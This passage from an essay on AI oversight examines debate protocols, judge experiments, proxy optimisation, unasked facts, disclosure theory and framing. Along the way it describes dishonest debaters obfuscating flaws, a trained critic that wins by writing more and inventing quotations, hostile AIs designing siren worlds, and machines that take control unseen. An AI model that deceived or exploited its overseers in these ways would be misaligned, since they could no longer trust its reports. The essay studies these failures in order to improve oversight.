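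They also describe how to make them. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

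Checking steps at random does little to help a judge find a flaw in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and one fatal flaw. A judge who checks 100 random steps has a 1% chance of finding it, and needs to check 9,500 for a 95% chance. A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical, since every step the judge checks will be fine. The honest debater says that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the error, and a dishonest debater facing a sound argument can say the same. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources.

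Even an honest expert may be unable to justify a judgment to a layperson. Long experience may give the expert good reason to be 90% confident, while any argument the layperson could check would be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same problem for AI, where a computation may be short in the AI's own terms but impossibly long once broken into steps that people can judge.

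Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. The larger Bob's error, the more Alice earns, but only if she was right about its direction.

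Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only pick one at random, and it is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. So she gains very little by hiding flaws she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can match any dishonest Alice on average, using a limited multiple of her computing effort.

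An honest Alice has a harder time, because Bob can raise a little doubt about everything. If her conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true and each has a 5% chance of being false, the conclusion could have as much as a 50% chance of being false. The protocol therefore guarantees her success only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. The ten-step chain has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study gives the conclusion at most a 20% chance of being wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected the original definition of stability, which had led to an error in the main theorem.

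The protocol rejects a true conclusion if Alice has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and for factual claims that seems a reasonable tradeoff. It may be less reasonable for practical decisions. Whether a modest benefit justifies a modest risk can depend on small changes in several estimates, so many close calls would have only unstable arguments to support them.

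The bound on Bob's effort also grows quickly, because it includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims. For five subclaims that factor is about 33,000, and for ten it is about a billion. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks with every level of the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels below the top, it is 1/4,096, while the final human judgment is worth up to 1. Training would have to pick up a signal that small. The result makes obfuscation look less like a fatal objection to debate, but the protocol is not ready for use.

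If the AI is honest, overseers don't need to search its argument for lies, and can accept claims like "this number has factors" or "this bridge will hold" on trust. But they can't rely in the same way on its verdict about whether they would like a result, when that depends on hundreds of effects that each matter a little.

### Experiments with judges

The early experiments gave debaters an advantage by hiding information from the judge. In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two AI models argued for different answers to a question, and a judge who lacked the information they had chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

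*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as stand-ins for human judges and included mathematics, coding, logic and image problems. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the relevant text, but the results were mixed when the judge could see it.

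Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued the two sides, with sources, over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates. With a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultations.

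In the consultancy results, judges reached the correct answer about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it and about 37% of the time when the consultant argued against it. So a single truthful adviser did better than a debate, even though the judges had no assurance that it was honest. Much of debate's measured advantage is protection against a misleading adviser, which an overseer doesn't need under the sufficiency claim because that claim already assumes a truthful AI.

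*Confirmation bias* (2025) found, in two studies with human judges, that no form of assistance it tested did better overall than open consultancy, in which people consult a model that is free to give its best answer. To the researchers' knowledge, no published test had shown an oversight method beating open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues also tried one of the remedies Irving and colleagues had suggested. When they combined several people's verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried with human judges. Groups of AI judges didn't improve significantly, regardless of size. A panel of five people takes five times as many human hours as a single judge.

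Rhetoric can sway judges even when debaters can't invent facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read debates about four detective stories and name the culprit. The debaters could not make up facts, but in most versions one side used a rhetorical device, such as a logical fallacy, needless jargon or extra length. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to devices selected because they seemed likely to work. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using the device, and those who did were less likely to choose that side.

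Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because each story used only one order. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of stories, which may have differed in difficulty.

Training is a harder test than judging finished debates, because debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses during training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment in 2026, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued.

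But without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing more, and with a weakened judge it invented quotations. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it was still rewarded when the judge rejected them. Kenton and colleagues think that current debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless developers limit them. Their limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

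How much debate helps also depends on how the judge's ability compares with the debaters'. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped on code and logic problems when the judge was above a certain level of ability. According to Carro and colleagues, the same work found that debaters also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the debates in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable AI judges did better but more capable deceivers did not, which gives some reason for optimism.

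### Right answers and preferred outcomes

Nearly all of these experiments score judges against an answer that the researchers already know. This fits the purpose of much of the work, which Bowman (2023) describes in workshop slides as using language models to "correctly answer factual questions no human could otherwise answer". Researchers can score judges this way even on contested claims, as long as the dispute is about facts. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream and sceptical judges disagreed about COVID-19, but scientific articles showed which of them was right.

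An overseer choosing between plans often also has to judge which consequences are better. Suppose an AI truthfully reports that one hospital schedule will cut the average wait by a week, while another will leave the average unchanged but halve the longest waits. The overseer may understand both facts within a minute and still not know which schedule to choose. This overseer would succeed in an experiment that scores factual accuracy.

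There is little evidence about how debate works on such questions. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* leaves to future work the possibility of rating how good an answer is instead of marking it right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgments "may behave differently" from their mathematics problems, because there is no objective answer and a judge may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning.

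In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. From 300 questions, they kept the 145 that four AI models answered consistently when the wording changed. Before some debates, each model read a description of a judge likely to disagree with it and chose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had favoured before. When debaters spoke in turn, the AI judge favoured the second speaker, whereas Liu and colleagues' human judges seemed to favour the first.

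More encouragingly, the models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed, which is at least consistent with the hope that sincere positions are easier to defend. But in a separate comparison, their arguments were rated better when they argued against their own views. Carro and colleagues couldn't say whether any verdict was accurate, because the questions had no correct answers. The experiment also had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people came closer to choosing what they wanted.

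Researchers could test that more directly by asking people to make a choice after a ten-minute debate, then giving them a week with the same true information and seeing how often they change their minds. A low rate would suggest that quick judgments are a reasonable substitute for slow ones, at least when a week is long enough to think. Irving and colleagues propose a related experiment to test whether longer debates reduce bias on questions where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. They propose it because they doubt that success at telling cats from dogs would carry over to complex moral questions, where people may be unwilling to give up a mistaken first reaction.

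## Facts that nobody thinks to ask about

An AI that answers every question truthfully can still leave its overseers ignorant of an *unasked fact*, one that would change their choice but that none of their questions brings out. Sometimes people would understand the fact but don't think to ask about it, as when a family buying a house forgets about flight paths. At other times they lack the concept they would need to ask. A surgeon who had never heard of bacteria couldn't have asked which ones were on the scalpel. Reminders can help only when people forget to ask, because nobody can write a reminder about an idea they don't have.

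### Questions people could have asked

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved when his food did too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the story to introduce the danger of giving an AI an incomplete goal. A truthful adviser might not have saved Midas. Suppose he asks whether the power will work on any object, how pure the gold will be, and whether the power will last. The adviser answers correctly, and every answer pleases Midas. Because he is thinking about gold, he doesn't ask whether he will still be able to eat, though the answer would have stopped him.

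Real overseers would probably remember to ask about food, but they are likely to make more ordinary mistakes. They may overlook an effect that they would have recognised as important if anyone had mentioned it. Their employer may want plans judged on figures that are easy to defend in public, such as cost and delivery time. Or they may have grown attached to a plan and stopped looking for reasons against it. Any particular example looks easy to avoid, partly because describing it reveals the question that nobody asked.

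People can approve a plan on honest information and still be wrong about it because of a fact they didn't ask about. Their own judgment a little later is usually enough to show that the plan was bad. Midas welcomes the golden touch, then objects at dinner when his food turns to gold, though his values haven't changed. What people do, what they enjoy and what they say after careful thought are also evidence of what they want, and a plan can win approval at first while going against all of it. We can therefore call the approval a mistake without assuming a hidden essence of goodness that the overseers failed to detect.

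Oversights are harder to catch when a plan sets up a procedure instead of a result. Suppose overseers approve a council of AI systems that will study ethics for a year and then act on its conclusions. The AI truthfully describes the first steps, which all sound sensible. Few people would think to ask how much the conclusions depend on the values the council starts with. If councils with very different starting values would all reach the same conclusions, the procedure may have discarded most of what its founders cared about, or it may have led every council to the same moral truth. It isn't obvious how an overseer would tell which had happened.

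### Searching for plans that pass

Forgetting to ask a question does limited harm when a plan comes from an ordinary source. A builder hasn't searched a billion designs for the one that most impresses buyers who never ask about damp. A powerful AI might do something close to that without intending to hide the damp. If developers train it on approval, or pick the best-rated of many candidate plans, they select for plans that do well on the questions people ask.

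Few researchers, if any, propose making an AI honest and then maximising human approval. Milder versions are more common, such as building a possibly dangerous system and auditing it before release. But information about the audit can influence the system's development. Developers might train on the audit's questions, or discard candidates that do badly and try again. Either practice favours systems that pass, so passing may not mean the system is safe.

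In a thought experiment from alignment research, a hostile AI designs possible future worlds and shows them to human inspectors, who approve or reject each one. The AI has to carry out every step honestly, so it can choose only which worlds to offer. But inspectors can examine only a tiny part of a whole world, so the AI can design one that looks wonderful wherever they are likely to look and has terrible suffering everywhere else. Researchers call this a *siren world*. Even without a hostile AI, a thorough enough search for the world that inspectors like best could find a siren world, because siren worlds are among the possible worlds whether or not anyone designs them.

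A *marketing world* is one that scores extremely well on the inspectors' criteria, whether or not it hides anything. Suppose two designers compete to produce the world with the most visible happiness, and one fills a world with free people who have good lives while the other uses puppets that smile all day. The second designer wins, because free people with good lives still frown sometimes.

Truthful answers make both tricks much harder than the thought experiment suggests. An inspector who might miss the suffering by only looking around can ask "Is anyone here in agony?" and be told yes. Asking "Are these people puppets?" exposes the other trick. With an honest AI, the only defects that go undetected are those that no question covers, but a powerful search for the highest score may produce exactly those defects.

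A more thorough search can give a worse result. Suppose one possible world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world, and inspectors always prefer a siren world if they see one. An AI that draws 10¹⁰² worlds at random should find about 100 acceptable ones, and has only about a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of finding a siren world. If it draws 10¹²² worlds, it should find about 100 siren worlds, and the inspectors will choose one of them. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real proportions and no real AI would draw worlds at random.

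It also suggests remedies. Overseers could take the first plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best, or they could limit the options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions allow about 33.6 million combinations, probably too few to include a siren world by accident. These combinations are also more promising than as many random worlds, because people picked the decisions for their importance. Limiting the options only works if none of them is to switch on another AI that maximises approval.

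The argument so far has a gap, because a high score on the questions people ask isn't in itself evidence that everything else is bad. If the things people ask about were unrelated to the things they forget, picking the top-scoring plan from a set of decent ones would leave the forgotten things about average. The argument needs a reason for them to be worse, and the usual one is scarcity.

### Ten units and two goods

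Suppose a town has ten units of land to divide between housing, *x*, and woodland, *y*. Its overseers value the result at

√*x* + √*y*,

so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. They ask about housing and forget about woodland. The AI finds the plan with the most housing and truthfully reports that it contains ten units.

| Housing (*x*) | Woodland (*y*) | Value to the overseers |
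|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The even split is worth 4.47, and the plan the overseers get is worth 3.16. In a town that starts with two units of housing, asking for more housing works well at first. The overseers could approve three expansions, be happy with each result, and reasonably conclude that they are asking the right question. Each expansion after that makes things worse, and the last one adds housing worth 0.16 while destroying woodland worth 1.

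Good's ideal chooser wouldn't make this mistake. It would remember that it cares about woodland and work out that ten units of housing leave no room for it. Even if it didn't know the total, it would suspect that a plan with so much housing had sacrificed something. For such a chooser, a true answer about housing alone can't lower the expected result. The human overseers go wrong because they judge the whole plan by the answer about housing and don't think about woodland.

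A *proxy* is a simplified measure that stands in for what people care about, as housing does here. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* suggests two ways to measure the damage from maximising one. *Ideal proxy loss* compares the result with the best available option, and here it is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. *Actual proxy loss* compares the result with the starting point. For a town that began with eight units of woodland, it is 4.24 − 3.16 = 1.08. The ideal loss also shows how much the missing question is worth to these overseers. Finding and acting on everything they value would be worthwhile if the effort took away less than 1.31 in value.

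### When neglect must be costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result. In their model, the world has *L* attributes, a person wants more of each, and resources are limited. An AI maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. The model also applies when the AI answers honestly, because overseers who rank plans by the answers to a few questions, and have the AI find the top-ranked plan, are also maximising an incomplete proxy.

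Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. An even mix gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises revenue and engagement equally and lets the others fall to zero, the total is about 14.1. The researchers found that optimising any two of the four eventually reduced the total.

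In the first theorem, when the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. This is because if any woodland were left, the AI could clear a little of it to build more housing, so it wouldn't yet have maximised housing. The proof requires costs to rise continuously with every attribute and the proxy to rise continuously with every attribute it includes.

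Reaching the lowest possible value needn't be a disaster. If the law protected four units of woodland, the plan with the most housing would be worth √6 + √4 = 4.45, almost as much as the even split. The second theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Let *U*(*s*) be the value of a state *s*, and let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that there are enough resources for it. The condition is that, for every level of value *u*, the set

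{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is *compact*. Roughly, this means that anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to the following. For any incomplete proxy, any level *u* and any omitted attribute, maximising the proxy eventually drives the true value down to *u* or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

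Diminishing returns are often enough to meet the condition. It holds if value and cost are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, the value each attribute adds per unit of cost keeps falling toward zero, and the cost of a further unit never drops below some fixed positive amount.

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It rules out any value function with a floor, yet people can lose by neglecting things even if there is a limit to how bad life can get. The town is an example, since its value can't fall below zero. Compactness also doesn't guarantee a loss when the omitted attribute can't fall very far. Neth instead proposes *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Fully maximising the proxy then always leaves people worse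 off than they were.

A town that already uses all ten units, with some of each good, meets Neth's condition, but a town with one unit of housing, one of woodland and eight of wasteland doesn't. The second town's value rises from 2 to 3.16 even though its woodland disappears. So incomplete questions are more dangerous to people who already have a good balance of things they care about than to people with a lot of unused resources. Neth's result, like the theorems, is about the long run and doesn't show how soon the losses begin.

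Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two main solutions. One is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that more housing is always a real gain. But an AI that doesn't know which attributes matter would have to avoid changing almost anything. The other is to keep revising the proxy. If the AI never wastes resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react, they can make steady progress by having it work in small steps on whatever currently matters most to them. If it might waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

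Neth objects that revising the proxy this way requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, when they adopted a proxy because they couldn't. This objection is somewhat weaker if the AI is honest, because it can estimate anything people can name, including things they could never measure themselves. But its honesty doesn't help with an attribute that nobody thinks to ask about. Neth also discusses the less demanding strategy of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. That works for woodland, which people can see disappearing, but if the houses were slowly draining the groundwater, people might not notice until decades later.

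### Facts outside people's concepts

The woodland was at least something the overseers had a word for. An AI may keep track of things for which people have no words at all. To see what the ELK report's direct translator leaves out, let *S′* be the possible histories of the world as the AI describes them, and *S* the possible histories as people describe them. The translator needs a map

*c* : *S′* → *S*.

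It works out what the AI believes in *S′*, uses *c* to convert this into the human description *S*, and answers from that. *S* is usually less detailed than *S′*, so *c* discards information. If two histories *s′*₁ and *s′*₂ differ only in ways that people can't describe, then *c*(*s′*₁) = *c*(*s′*₂), and every question gets the same answer in both cases. If people had only forgotten to ask the right question, they might eventually reach it by asking more, but no question can distinguish these two histories as long as people's concepts stay the same.

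Suppose an AI models bacteria, but the people it advises don't know that bacteria exist. When the AI translates its beliefs for them, the translation leaves out which bacteria live where. They learn only that Alice is sick and that sickness is unpredictable. If they didn't even have the concept of sickness, they would learn only that Alice coughs a lot.

In a more worrying case, an AI's plan fills the world with microscopic machines that people have no way of describing. The machines could easily overpower humanity, and computers built from them are steering events. In human terms, nothing has changed, and people still hold their offices and give their orders. When overseers ask "Are we in control?", the answer that comes through the map is yes. When they ask whether they are free to think things over without interference, the answer may be wrong too, because the machines may be influencing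 what they think.

Researchers working on this problem reply, fairly optimistically, that events people can't understand matter only if they have effects people can. The surgeon who has never heard of bacteria can still understand "More of your patients will die if you don't wash your hands." If the machines are going to kill people, imprison them or take their money, the AI can report that without describing the machines.

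The reply also covers subtler interference. Suppose the machines slightly alter events in people's brains that everyone had assumed were random, so that people gradually choose to make more paperclips. People don't need to understand how the machines do this. If the AI knows that the events favour paperclips, it can tell them, and they can decide not to trust choices made under that influence.

The AI might look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades. But if it is deliberately using the machines to cause trouble decades from now, it must be reasoning somehow about distant effects, and an honest AI could share that reasoning. If the reasoning takes place inside computers made of the machines, the AI must either understand in general terms why those computers will produce the result or simulate them in detail, and either way there is knowledge to translate. This defence works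 less well for accidents. An AI that releases the machines for some harmless short-term purpose, without considering the next century, has no forecast to share.

The reply also still requires people to ask about the effects. Someone who has never heard of the machines is unlikely to ask whether random events in their brain favour paperclips. They might ask something broader, such as "Is anything influencing our decisions in a way we would object to?" That would reveal the machines, but only if the AI can tell which influences people would object to. So the reply often replaces the problem of lacking a concept with the problem of not thinking to ask a question, which is progress because people can do something about the second problem.

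This reasoning is less convincing for things that matter in themselves. Imagine a quarry that crushes fossils centuries before anyone has the idea of an extinct species. The owner could ask about every effect on wages, water and health, and learn nothing troubling. Later generations would regret the loss but could not undo it. A defender can answer that people should keep their options open until they have learned the missing concepts (see "Leaving the hard questions to people's later judgment"). But someone would first have to recognise that the fossils are worth keeping, and in this example only the AI could do that.

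An AI could also do more than translate what it knows into concepts people already have. Suppose Alice carries unusual bacteria that will never make her ill. Neither "sick" nor "not sick" is quite right, and a helpful AI would explain that the case is odd, even if it couldn't convey its whole model. It might also warn people that the plan with the tiny machines involves something they have no word for. Offering such explanations and warnings goes beyond narrow elicitation. The AI would still have to judge which details deserve a warning, since almost any plan involves countless details people have no words for.

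### Asking what people would regret

Overseers could get the AI's help in finding the questions they have missed, by asking "What would we regret not asking?" or "Which fact about this plan would be most likely to change our minds?" Anyone with access to a powerful and honest AI should start with questions like these.

To answer well, the AI has to know what people care about. In the housing example, it must know that the overseers value woodland, and roughly how much. If it believes they care only about housing, it will truthfully answer that they have missed nothing, and they will lose 1.31 even though it didn't lie. An AI that has learned from vast amounts of human writing seems likely to know about many ordinary concerns. It would surely know that Midas needs to eat. Regret questions should therefore close much of the gap that forgetfulness leaves, and probably most of it where the stakes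 are obvious.

An AI can't meet a requirement never to mislead anyone, because almost any true answer can lead a listener to some wrong conclusions, and the AI can't correct them all. It has to choose which ones matter enough to correct. "Don't mislead people about anything important" is a sensible rule, but applying it requires judging what is important to people. A defender who uses this rule is assuming more than an AI that gives its best guess when asked.

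A question about regret can also leave a loophole. People regret only what they find out about. If the fossils disappear without anyone learning that they existed, the truthful answer to "Will we regret this?" is no. The answer is also no if the plan changes people so that they stop caring. An AI that searched for the plan with the least predicted regret might therefore favour plans that keep people ignorant, which is the same problem as in the marketing world but with a different score. "Would we object today if we understood everything you know about this plan?" is a better question, but it assumes there is a definite fact about what people would think if they understood that much more, which may not always be true (see "Whether full information settles what a person wants").

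The AI's understanding of people matters even more when overseers have limited time. If a plan has 10,000 side effects, overseers may read only the 50 that the AI ranks highest, and they will miss any important one that it ranks too low.

Regret questions can help even when people lack the relevant concepts. The AI could say that people would object to the tiny machines if they understood them, and the overseers could sensibly reject the plan on that basis alone. But they would be relying on the AI's prediction of their judgment rather than judging the machines themselves. This departs from the original argument that an AI only has to supply the facts because people can supply the values.

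### What silence gives away

People have long dealt with advisers who tell the truth but not all of it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime, counting price and fuel. Even if the chart is accurate, a wary customer might wonder why the salesman chose it and whether the furnace often breaks down, and a rival salesman would be happy to answer.

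A wary listener can sometimes get a speaker to disclose everything, even without a rival speaker. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981. They considered a speaker who can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses. Smith explains the reasoning in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students who can show or hide their grade averages. The averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and everyone wants to look as good as possible. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 show their grades. An employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of the rest, so everyone above 2.9 has a reason to show their grades. Once they do, the average among silent students drops to 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 has a reason to do the same. This continues until practically everyone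 has disclosed, a process economists call *unravelling*.

The employer's suspicion is the main reason that the facts are disclosed. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) analyses a buyer who assumes that a product has the lowest quality consistent with whatever the seller has certified. The seller can then do no better than to reveal the true quality. Overseers could likewise assume that an AI's plan will leave no woodland unless the AI mentions some. An AI whose training rewards approval would then have reason to mention any woodland that its plan preserves.

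Unravelling breaks down if the listener can't tell whether the speaker has anything to disclose. Dye (1985) showed this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which tries to explain why company managers keep quiet about information that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news. Suppose that 20 of every 100 students have no grades yet and can't prove it, and that their expected average is 3.0. Among the other 80, about 25 have grades below about 2.62, with an average of 2.31. If those 25 keep quiet, the 45 silent students together average about 2.62, so each of the 25 does better by staying silent. Even if only five in 100 had no grades, everyone below about 2.37 would stay silent.

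Overseers are in a similar position, since they seldom know what an AI knows. If it doesn't mention groundwater, it may have found a problem or it may never have looked. But unlike Dye's managers, an honest AI can't pretend to be ignorant. Overseers can ask "Do you know how this plan would affect the groundwater?" If the AI says yes and offers nothing more, they should expect the worst or ask what it knows. Truthful answers therefore solve this problem wherever people can name the subject.

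People can't be suspicious about a subject they have never thought of. Heifetz and colleagues show this with a product that has two aspects of quality, only one of which the buyer knows about. If the product is good in the hidden aspect, the seller points it out and sells more. If it is bad, the seller says nothing, and the buyer, unaware that anything is missing, assumes the product is ordinary. The seller still reveals the truth about the familiar aspect, because the buyer would be suspicious of silence about it. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) conclude that a monopolist whose product may have harmful effects is less likely to disclose them when a larger share of customers don't know that such effects are possible.

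In a debate, a second AI can raise a fact that a lone adviser would avoid. In the holiday debate, the second debater had every reason to mention the expedited passport. An AI arguing against the all-housing plan would have the same reason to mention woodland, even if the judge hadn't thought of it. This is probably debate's biggest advantage over an honest adviser that only answers questions. The advantage is lost if both debaters share a blind spot, which is a real danger when they are copies of one model. If neither believes that people value woodland, neither will expect to win by mentioning it.

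A subject that is entirely new to the judge is harder, because the rival has to explain it as well as mention it. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) tested the theory with people playing buyers and sellers. Some buyers knew about both aspects of a product's quality, and others didn't know the second existed. As predicted, the results were consistent with full disclosure only when buyers knew about both, though not quite for the reason the theory gave. Some sellers naively raised the second aspect with buyers who had never heard of it, which confused them. A judge who first hears of the tiny machines halfway through a short debate would have far more to take in than these buyers, who were dealing with a simple product in a laboratory game.

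## True answers that steer a choice by their wording or selection

Suppose overseers ask about everything that matters to them, and the AI answers truthfully. The AI still has to choose its wording, which facts to mention first, and which to leave for a follow-up question. If other true answers would have led the same overseers to approve a different plan, their decision depended partly on the AI's choices.

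### The same deaths in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students a problem about an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 read that "200 people will be saved" under the first of two programmes, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that "400 people will die" under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme.

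If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. The difference in their answers is a *framing effect*, a change in choice caused by describing the same facts in different words. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose the starting point is 600 deaths and saving *n* lives feels worth √*n*. The sure programme is then worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and the gamble ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2. The other wording makes zero deaths the starting point. If losing *n* lives feels like −√*n*, the sure programme is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble ⅔ × (−√600) ≈ −16.3, so the gamble now seems better. The full theory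 also adjusts the probabilities, but this part is enough to reverse the choice.

Tversky and Kahneman also describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about an imaginary vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common viruses with the same symptoms. An honest AI recommending a safety measure would often have to choose between two accurate descriptions like these.

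The disease result has replicated fairly well, though with a smaller effect than first reported. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants. They found an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size, according to Gaines (2025) in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*.

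The critic Mandel suspected that the gap between the two versions arose because "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap shrank to 16 percentage points (59% against 43%). The research blog Data Colada then ran Mandel's procedure with about two and a half times as many people and found a strong effect even with "exactly".

Gaines hoped that a real pandemic would make people think harder about the problem. In autumn 2020, 1,000 Americans answered a version about COVID-19 restrictions, and the gap was about five percentage points, small enough to be chance. But most of the 11 other pandemic results Gaines collected were at least as large as the one from the 36 samples, so wording may sway overseers even when their decisions are serious. In Gaines's own survey, people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 showed a gap of about 20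 points, against 6 for people who didn't, though the group who did was too small to settle much. Expertise may not help either. Gaines cites Daniel Kahneman's later recollection that Amos Tversky got the same result from public-health officials.

Framing also affects judgments of right and wrong. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of half a standard deviation when different people read different wordings. Correcting for a tendency to publish only positive results reduced the estimate.

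### A prosecutor who hides nothing

Wording affects people's choices because they don't reason like Good's ideal chooser, but the selection of evidence can steer even a listener who does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a hypothetical prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report the full results honestly.

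With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate test, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
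|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

When the test points to guilt, the defendant is guilty with probability 30/60, or one half. This leaves the judge indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge convicts. (Without that assumption, the prosecutor could make the test slightly more accurate.) So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent, how the test works, and why the prosecutor chose it.

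The judge gets 70 of the 100 cases right, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Acquitting everyone would also have been right 70 times. The free evidence makes the judge's decisions no worse on average, as Good's theorem requires, but it doesn't improve them either, so only the prosecutor benefits.

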